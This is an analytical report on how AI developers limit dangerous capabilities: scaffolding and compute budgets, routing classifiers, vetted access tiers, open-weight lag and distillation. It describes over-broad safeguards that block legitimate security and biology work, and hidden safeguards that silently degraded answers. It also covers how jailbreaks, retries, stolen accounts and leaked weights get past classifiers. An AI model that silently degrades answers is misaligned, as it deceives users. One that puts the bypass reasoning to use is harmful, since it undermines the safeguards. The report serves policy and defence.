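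Separate attempts can still use the budget better than one long run. With the same total number of tokens, ten short runs solved 61% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, while one long run solved 42%. On the programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was only from 67% to 70%, since each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. In both cases, a problem counted as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, so in practice someone would still have to identify the successful run.

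### Recognising the right answer

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the success of a system that chooses among candidates as a product:

success = P(at least one candidate is correct) × P(the system picks a correct one, if there is one)

In one test, five low-cost models each worked on 100 programming tasks. With one attempt per task, the models solved 419 of the 500. When each model made three attempts and then judged which one to keep, the total fell to 376. The judge often returned no usable choice, and keeping the first program in those cases would have recovered 61 solutions. The best method used no judge. It ran each program on the examples that came with the task and kept the one that passed the most, which gave 453 solutions.

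Hacking suits this kind of checking because an attacker can see whether an exploit works, whereas someone who asks for help with a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether an answer was right. Extra attempts should therefore help more with hacking than with biology, although no study here compared the two directly. McFadyen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 percentage points when the software showed the model whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it didn't. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, larger token budgets barely helped.

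In a real attack, a failed attempt can also change the target or alert its owner. Yang and colleagues faced a harmless version of this problem with agents that operate apps. The agents' actions change the apps' data, so the researchers couldn't discard a bad attempt. Instead, the models compared several plans and carried out only one. Comparing plans barely helped the best of the five models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solved at most 51% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 92.5% with a single attempt. An attacker can partly avoid the problem of failed attempts by practising on a private copy of the software.

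The gap between those two models also suggests that run-time compute can't freely replace training, which matters for caps on training compute. In mathematics, three attempts and a judge raised Flash's score from 77% to 87%, but Opus 5.5 scored 95% in one attempt and cost less. Programming was the exception, since Flash was already ahead there.

### What a developer can restrict

A developer that hosts its own model can lower the reasoning effort, cap tokens per request or per day, slow the rate of requests, or shorten the context window. It can also reserve built-in features such as retained reasoning for some customers, and forbid certain kinds of automation in its terms of use.

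Lowering the effort is unreliable, as Astra's scores in the Provider Adapter show. Withholding retained reasoning looks more promising, because the reasoning stays on the developer's servers and an outsider can't copy the feature exactly, but an outsider can still build a substitute. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside team's harness that let the model run code, and Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including search algorithms, planners and lasting notes. A strong model able to run code can apparently produce some of the missing scaffolding itself.

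Land's project unintentionally tested several other restrictions. In his own run on the public puzzles, 84% of his requests to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors. The software retried them and scored 76.1%. In ARC Prize's official run, a privacy setting also switched off the models' tools, and the score was 72.9%. The official run cost about twice as much per puzzle, which Land attributes to failed requests. The obstacles therefore raised the price more than they lowered the score, though a developer trying to stop him could have set much stricter limits.

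Price alone is unlikely to stop anyone either. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a hacking run cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

| Restriction | When customers write their own scaffolding | When outsiders run the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | Remains, but good scaffolding can make up for it | Users choose the setting |
| Token and rate limits | Remain for each account | Only the cost of hardware remains |
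| Context length | Remains for each request; notes and summaries help users to work around it | The length the model can handle remains, unless someone trains it further |
| Built-in features | The developer can withdraw them; users can build substitutes | Users can keep the model's reasoning themselves |
| Terms of use | The developer can close an account | A licence may remain, but the developer can't see who breaks it |

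The cost of hardware is a small obstacle for a single task. Yang and colleagues paid a cloud service $0.62 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, and less for input, so 50 million tokens would cost at most $31. Outsiders also don't have to write the scaffolding themselves, since people such as Land publish their source code.

### Why a weak scaffold understates a model

A test measures the model together with its scaffolding and budget. If the scaffolding is weak or the budget is small, a dangerous model may look safe. This error grows as models improve, because newer models generally make better use of large budgets. For models released over the past year, AISI found that its measure of progress in hacking rose about 60% faster when it allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million.

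AISI still uses the smaller budget of 2.5 million tokens, with a simple scaffold, to compare models over time, as it explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Without the cap, the best models solved so many tasks that AISI couldn't estimate their limits. AISI acknowledges that the capped setup understates what models can do. The setup is reasonable for tracking a trend, but it would be a mistake for a developer to use it to decide whether a model is safe to release.

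More elaborate scaffolding doesn't guarantee a better test. When Yang and colleagues had MiniMax M2.5 compare plans before using the apps, a stage of the procedure failed in 159 of 160 tasks. The model's score fell from 12% to nearly zero, although its abilities hadn't changed.

AISI recommends reporting success as a curve over many budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a lower bound. AISI is also trying to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This shows how a limit affects an attacker's expenses. If attempts cost $10 each and one in 50 works, a success costs $500 on average.

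Even a thorough test can use only the scaffolding that exists at the time. Wallace and colleagues' fine-tuned gpt-oss failed at hacking partly because it managed its time badly and gave up too soon, and better scaffolding might help with both. Davidson and colleagues suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by introducing protections while a model's measured capabilities are still below the level they consider dangerous. A company that hosts its model can repeat the tests as scaffolding improves and tighten its limits if necessary. For an open-weight model, the buffer has to cover every improvement people will make after release, and nobody knows how large those improvements will be.

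## Routing requests and users to different models

A company that hosts several models can withhold a capability by sending risky requests to a weaker model or by reserving its strongest model for vetted users.

### How a router limits what users get

A router identifies risky requests with a classifier, which can examine the request, the reply or the main model's internal activations. Checking the request lets the company act before it uses compute to generate an answer, but a request for one step of an attack may look like ordinary programming. Checking the reply covers what the user would receive, but a company that displays text as the model writes it must be able to stop partway. Checking activations takes little extra compute because the model already produces them, and they may reveal a request's subject even when the wording hides it.

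An agent reads much more than its user's messages. On Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also checks files, search results, the model's memory and material from connected services, so a document the user didn't write can trigger the limit.

The router passes a request to the main model if the classifier's score is below a threshold. Otherwise, it refuses the request or sends it to a fallback model. A fallback is better for people whom the classifier has flagged by mistake, because they still get an answer.

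Other routers exist mainly to save compute. The one OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025 chooses between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. When it chooses badly, the user gets a worse answer or OpenAI wastes compute on unnecessary reasoning. A router that limits capability also has to handle people who reword their requests until one gets through.

How much the limit achieves depends on the fallback as well as the classifier:

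success in the target domain = m × main model's success + (1 − m) × fallback's success

where m is the share of target-domain requests that the classifier misses. In Anthropic's Firefox tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced complete exploits in 88% of its attempts and Opus 4.8 in 9%. With those two as main model and fallback, and an invented miss rate of 5%, the average would be about 13%. Some two-thirds of that comes from the fallback, so a perfect classifier would only bring it down to 9%. To go lower, the company would need a weaker fallback or safeguards on the fallback too, which Opus 4.8 has. Building an exploit really takes many requests, any of which the classifier might flag, so the figure is only an illustration.

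### Why most diverted requests are harmless

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 belong to the target domain. Its classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest (all these numbers are invented). Then

target-domain requests caught = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

target-domain requests missed = 50

harmless requests diverted = 0.005 × 9,999,000 ≈ 50,000

About 98% of the diverted requests are harmless. The classifier correctly labels 99.5% of harmless requests, but there are about 10,000 of them for every dangerous one, so false alarms outnumber real catches by about 50 to 1.

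The false alarms also affect some users more than others. Someone who uses the service for recipes may never see one, while a security researcher, whose ordinary questions resemble an attacker's, may see them every day. An average rate of 0.5% is a poor measure of how well the service works for the researcher.

A company can reduce the number of false alarms with a second, stronger check. The first classifier has to use little compute because it runs on everything. The second can be a larger model that reads the whole conversation, since it only runs on what the first one flags. OpenAI already monitors its training runs this way. The company can also lower the first classifier's threshold, because the second check clears most of the extra false alarms.

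Suppose the first check now catches 99% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The second check costs 20 times as much per request. It confirms 97% of the dangerous requests it receives and clears 99% of the harmless ones.

| | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests missed | 50 | 40 |
| Harmless requests diverted | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmless share of diverted requests | 98% | 84% |
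| Cost, in units of one cheap check | 10 million | 20 million |

Using the stronger check on everything would use 200 million units. Two checks work much better than one here, but most of the people they affect have still done nothing wrong. The result also depends on the second check recognising what the first one flags, and the second adds nothing if an attacker finds a disguise that gets past both.

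### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The same underlying model also runs with fewer safeguards as Mythos 5, so Mythos 5 users and the public get different capabilities from the same weights. Mythos 5 initially went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also lists the US government and approved biology researchers as users.

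When Fable 5's classifiers flag a cyber request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic has published the four categories that the classifiers are trained to separate.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in tests), writing exploits | Block for now |
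| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying captured malware | Allow, apart from mistakes |

High-risk dual use is the hardest category because its tasks are part of a security professional's normal work. Whether a task is legitimate depends on who is doing it and who authorised it, which even a better classifier can't determine from the text. When it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic had already begun to exempt security professionals who applied for access. For Fable 5, it expected to block this category until it had "better controls to limit access to known good actors".

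The classifiers also block some requests that Anthropic knows are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says it is much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that slightly shifts what the classifiers block will usually let through only the harmless requests inside the margin.

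Routing also disrupts honest users' work. Anthropic acknowledges that many have complained the safeguards are too broad. On its support site, it tells people doing routine cyber work to expect high fallback rates, and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development because the classifiers catch a large fraction of dual-use biology questions. According to Forrester, Anthropic puts the fallback rate at under 5% of sessions, but the rate may be higher for users such as toxicologists.

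Anthropic defends its broad biology classifier by pointing out that misuse could be catastrophic. The fallback model for biology was Opus 4.8 at launch and is now the more capable Opus 5. The change helps researchers whose requests the classifier diverts, but it also gives more capable help to anyone else who asks.

### Limiting users without telling them

Fable 5 also had safeguards against helping people develop leading language models. At launch, users couldn't see them. When a classifier flagged a request, the system gave a worse answer without notifying the developer or recording anything in the logs, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Two days later, after a backlash, Anthropic conceded it had made the "wrong tradeoff". It switched to visibly redirecting flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and giving a reason to developers whose own programs call the model.

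Anthropic's developer account explained why Fable 5's safeguards were originally invisible in a post that the Hacker News user frb reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false positives.

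An attacker can learn from each visible fallback that a wording failed, and from each normal answer that it worked. But hidden limits also deceive people who have done nothing wrong. A customer may spend days looking for a bug in their own software, and a researcher who tests the model will unknowingly publish a score for a weakened version. Outsiders can't measure the false-positive rate of a limit they can't see, so they would have to take Anthropic's word that it was very low.

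### The export order of June 2026

A company can only sort users by what it knows about them. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to immediately bar foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. An email address and a payment card don't establish citizenship, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

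The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic examined the report, it found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, then, the bypass gave an attacker nothing that other models didn't already provide.

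Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre tried both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

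Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the bypass was minor, but the comparison with weaker models is the right one. Anthropic has since proposed a five-level scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The scale combines how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it rates zero regardless of the other factors. For example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would rate zero today, because every security scanner now detects that flaw.

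### OpenAI's tiers for defenders

OpenAI described a similar plan in December 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, the company would use detection tools that could "block or reroute unsafe activity" and would give qualifying users trusted access. By August 2026, OpenAI was screening cyber requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and acknowledged that the screens also blocked legitimate defensive work.

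OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two access tiers for people and organisations that OpenAI has approved. Daybreak Blue gives them general models, including Sol, without the screens around them. OpenAI recommends this tier to most defenders, for work like reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, and is meant for people who write exploits or test defences by attacking them.

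OpenAI measured how often each option responds to advanced requests, such as ones about getting around a login or chaining several exploits together.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screens made almost no difference on these requests, because Sol itself still refused them. Blue removes the screens but leaves the refusal training in Sol's weights, so OpenAI had to train a different model to get past the refusals. The two tiers therefore differ in what their models tend to do as well as in who may use them.

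GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol differ less in skill than in which tasks they will attempt. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, but Sol did better on the harder ExploitBench within the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol also scored higher at finding flaws and writing them up. For many tasks, then, a Red customer mainly gets a model that will attempt them.

Applicants to either tier go through identity checks, accept restrictions on use and sign legal statements, and OpenAI monitors what they do. Since 1 September, it has required individual account holders to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device. OpenAI also lets approved partners build Daybreak models into their own security products. This gives many more defenders access, but OpenAI depends partly on how carefully its partners choose and monitor their customers.

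### GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released a security model built from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cyber capability, a level above its rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and at first gave it only to selected Red customers.

The tiers differ greatly on RemoteExploitBench, a test of attacking software from another machine. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and Astra under Daybreak Blue refused every one, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber reportedly failed only one task, which implies a test of about 20. That is too few to estimate either rate precisely, but chance can't explain a difference this large.

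Astra's score of zero still doesn't measure its ability. It evidently did take part in a test of finding weaknesses in websites, where it scored 32% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3%. The AI Security Institute has also tested Astra with its safeguards off, on a simulated company network that security specialists had helped to harden. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

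These runs show that the general model has considerable offensive skill, which its safeguards keep from ordinary users and largely from Blue customers too. They don't show that Astra could break into a well-defended company, because the network had no staff watching for intruders and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than the institute intended.

A model that seldom refuses must reliably attack only the targets it is assigned. In tests with a tempting target outside the assigned task, GPT-6 Cyber left that target alone 99.93% of the time without special instructions, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That is about 7 violations per 10,000 tests, down from 551.

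### Whether tiers help defenders

OpenAI argues for tiers because it expects attackers to use AI at scale before long and wants defenders to find and repair flaws before then. GPT-6 Cyber's early results support the idea that a head start is useful. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and that Mozilla has released fixes for many of them. The model also produced working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* says that 588 of them were new.

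OpenAI also releases each model gradually through the tiers. It opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers 87 days after introducing it, on the same day it released GPT-6 Cyber. It planned to give all Red customers GPT-6 Cyber within weeks.

But finding flaws quickly doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes them and users install the fixes. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who sometimes use it to work out how to exploit machines that don't have it yet. A head start of a few weeks may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but probably not for a hospital that runs old equipment.

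Critics think tiers hold back the wrong people. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. A defender who follows the rules has to apply, wait and explain their work, while a criminal can use another model without permission.

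This complaint has some merit, since most of the users a classifier diverts will be harmless. The disadvantage is greatest where other models are nearly as good as the restricted one. Where no widely available model comes close, attackers have no equivalent to use, so withholding the ability from them justifies more inconvenience. Anthropic tries to apply this principle to Fable 5 by blocking searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. If it keeps to that rule, it will have to loosen the limit as those models improve.

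Nearly everyone in this debate has a stake in the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic decide who gets the best tools and charge for them, and strong safeguards help them persuade governments to let them release the next model. They also design most of the tests of those safeguards. The customers quoted in OpenAI's announcements had early access to the models they praise, and the security researchers who want fewer restrictions would themselves benefit from the change. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but independent figures for how often each tier turns away legitimate defenders would be more useful than more testimonials. Neither company's announcements include such figures.

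### Misses, stolen accounts and leaked weights

Even a classifier that catches 95% of dangerous requests is weak against someone who needs only one answer and can keep trying. After 14 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 51%.

The classifier is much more effective against a task that needs many answers in a row. If someone needs ten answers and can't retry, the chance that the classifier misses all ten requests is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Routing should therefore hinder a long attack on a network more than a single question about a pathogen. This calculation doesn't apply if an attacker finds a wording that works every time. That is why Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a range of harmful behaviour. It had found none for Fable 5 by the end of June, but considers it probably impossible to make any model immune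 to jailbreaks.

A company can also look for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier and close them before an attempt succeeds. This requires keeping records, and Forrester reports that Anthropic requires all traffic to these models to be retained for 30 days. Customers with confidential data therefore lose some privacy, even if they never ask about hacking.

A stolen account in a vetted tier lets a thief avoid most of these obstacles. Each new member makes the tier more useful to defenders but also a little harder to guard. If 5,000 people had Red access and thieves took over one account in a thousand each year (both figures invented), OpenAI could expect five thefts a year. Each thief would get a model trained to refuse very little. Hardware keys make such thefts harder, and monitoring may catch a thief whose behaviour differs from the owner's. Neither does much to stop an approved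 customer who turns dishonest, because that person logs in normally and does the same sort of work as before.

If a model's weights leaked, routing would no longer limit its use, because the router and its checks are separate from the weights. A stolen copy of Astra would still have its refusals, though fine-tuning can probably remove them cheaply, while a stolen copy of GPT-6 Cyber would refuse very little.

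## When other models and sources supply what a limit removed

A limit applies to one system, but its users also have search engines, rival chatbots and open-weight models they can run themselves. The limit's effect depends on how much people can do with those alone.

### What a limited system still adds

Researchers call the help that a system gives on top of everything else its uplift:

uplift = P(success with the system and everything else) − P(success with everything else alone)

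Suppose 10% of a group could complete a dangerous task using only other sources, meaning books, videos, colleagues and other companies' models. Suppose also that 30% could complete it if they had the developer's unlimited system as well, and 12% if they had the limited one (all numbers here are invented). The limit cuts the system's uplift from 20 percentage points to 2. A year later, someone publishes an open-weight model nearly as good as the unlimited system, and 28% of the group can now succeed without the developer's help. The limit can then lower the success rate by at most 2 points. This happens without anyone bypassing the limit, and tests of the limited model alone would give the same results as before.

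Uplift also depends on the person. A system that teaches a novice a great deal may teach a specialist nothing.

A developer could use low uplift as an excuse to drop a limit, which is a problem if its rivals reason the same way. If two companies each remove a limit because the other's model offers the same help, neither model provides any uplift over the other, but everyone can get the help.

### How far open-weight models trail

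Open-weight models change the baseline permanently because nobody can withdraw them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. It compared models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

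That is a lenient standard. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the average lag rises to six months. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. AISI compared models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between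 January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

AISI made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. It considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer network simulations. Price is no obstacle to using the open-weight models, since a long run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

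Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reported in April that Lyptus Research had found a lag of about 5.7 months in offensive hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

The lag may be longer for the hardest tasks. AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and failed at the hardest levels of ExploitBench. AISI also warns that its four-to-seven-month figure for the lag doesn't predict when open-weight models will match the sudden jump it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But open-weight models can already do serious damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public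 but had not yet reached users.

### How long a limit can hold back an ability

Suppose a developer's new model has a dangerous ability that no other available model has, and the developer limits it perfectly. The limit works until someone else supplies the ability:

time held back = date of the first other source − date the developer would have released the ability

If the developer would have released the ability in January, a rival offers it without a limit in March, and an open-weight model has it in July, the limit delays access by two months. If the rival limits its model equally well, the delay is six months.

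The lag of open-weight models therefore estimates the delay well only if every closed developer at the same level imposes the limit. The estimate also assumes that open-weight developers impose no such limit themselves, although Moonshot has tried to with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Finally, it assumes that the ability reaches open-weight models on the average schedule, but the hardest exploits may not follow that schedule.

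Epoch AI's four months is also a poor guide to this delay because it counts from when the leading models moved clearly beyond the open-weight model's level. A limit would begin to matter earlier, when a leading model first reached that level. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index in August 2025. In Epoch AI's table, the first open-weight model to pass that score is Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 in April 2026, more than eight months later. AISI compares release dates of models with similar results, which is closer to what is needed for the calculation.

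Based on these figures, a limit shared by all the leading closed developers might delay a typical capability by four to eight months. A limit adopted by only one developer would cause a much shorter delay if a rival was close behind. The delay is useful mainly in fields such as computer security, where defenders can use the time to fix the flaws that attackers would exploit.

Open-weight developers may catch up partly by training on the limited model's answers. The discussion above leaves this out by treating the lag as independent of that model.

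### Learning from another model's answers

Developers can copy a rival's model by distillation. When Lee and colleagues distilled unlearned models, they trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for every token. Outsiders querying a hosted model usually get only text, so they train the student to predict that text like any other training text.

This can save a lot of reinforcement learning, because the teacher can provide worked solutions to tasks that the student always fails. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write new practice tasks.

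In 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of copying its models this way, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February 2026 that Chinese developers had moved on to more sophisticated, multi-stage methods.

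*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published the same month, reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. A follower can evidently start copying a new ability almost as soon as it becomes available.

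NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The three US security agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and claim that it significantly shortens the time they need to train a leading model. They also claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

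Some of the dates in the advisory can't be right. According to the advisory, DeepSeek was copying Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that China rejects the accusations. The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for stricter export controls on chips, and Computer Weekly notes that critics accuse the American companies of training on other people's work without permission. Measuring how much copying shortened the lag would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, which only the accused companies could do.

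A limit still gives some protection against this kind of copying. If the teacher never answers questions about making pathogens, the student gets no examples of such answers. But the campaigns that Anthropic describes targeted reasoning, programming and tool use, which no company can withhold from its customers. Because programming practice seems to carry over to hacking, a student can become better at hacking without any hacking examples. It is also unlikely to inherit the teacher's safeguards. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic claims that Z.ai extracted hacking ability itself from American models to build GLM-5.3.

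Researchers have combined limited models with other models to recover abilities that the limits were meant to withhold. They have also recovered some withheld ability by training a model on harmless-looking outputs from a limited one. A developer that tests only its own model would miss both problems.

### Defences against copying

Any single request in a copying campaign can look like ordinary work, so developers look for patterns across many requests and accounts. By February, Anthropic had built classifiers to detect these patterns, tightened identity checks on the kinds of accounts copiers abused most often, and begun sharing technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers.

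Anthropic's newer defences focus on the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, which is the most valuable material for a student model. The company now restricts how this reasoning can move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and bans or caps persistent offenders. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that copiers now collect about 90 to 99% less data. The company puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

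These are Anthropic's own figures, and they measure the data that copiers collect, not what their models learn from it. If Anthropic had cut MiniMax's 13 million exchanges by 99%, 130,000 would have remained. That could still be a useful training set, since some researchers have distilled strong reasoning models with about 1,000 examples. The defences also can't stop a company from buying records of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts, which Tom's Hardware describes as hard to prevent.

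The three US agencies recommend another defence: subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that the data is less useful. Like the hidden safeguards that Anthropic abandoned in Fable 5, this would also deceive honest customers whom the system wrongly suspects.

### What novices can do with and without models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models add to ordinary sources such as books, websites and videos. The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from a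 known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main outcome. The estimated difference of −1.4 percentage points was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came close to measuring the uplift of an unlimited system, which is the most that a limit could remove.

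The estimate is also very imprecise. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without them, or raising it 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with models as without, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

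The cell culture result shows why a comparison group matters. People traditionally learn this skill from a mentor, and the researchers had expected it to be difficult, yet more than half of the novices without models succeeded. With models, 68.8% succeeded, a difference of 13.5 points. Without a comparison group, the researchers would have attributed the full 68.8% to the models. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into words.

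The trial ran from June to August 2025, which limits what it can show about current systems. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and GPT-5 became available only after six weeks. Participants mainly used the models as chatbots, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and agents can do more of the planning and analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

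The baseline has also moved, because the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 has a higher overall score on Epoch AI's index than GPT-5, the strongest model in the trial by that measure. Anyone with suitable hardware can now run a model at least as good in general, though the index doesn't measure help in a laboratory. A new trial of the uplift from a closed model should therefore give the comparison group open-weight models too.

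### Published knowledge, scarce knowledge and practice

How easily other sources replace a limited model depends on what the limit removes.

| What the limit removes | What most readily replaces it | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Published knowledge | Search engines, textbooks and videos, or any model that can read them | Finding the right material and understanding it |
| Scarce knowledge | Specialists, or another model that has it | Reaching either of them |
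| Skill at a computer, such as hacking | An open-weight model, after some months | Tasks at the very top of the difficulty range |
| Skill with one's hands, such as laboratory work | Videos and practice | Time, equipment and repeated failures |

Published knowledge is the easiest to replace, since even O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use a text included in the prompt. Limiting a model's knowledge of published material therefore mostly deprives users of speed and explanation. That loss can still matter to a novice who can't follow a technical paper, but another company's model may be able to explain the paper.

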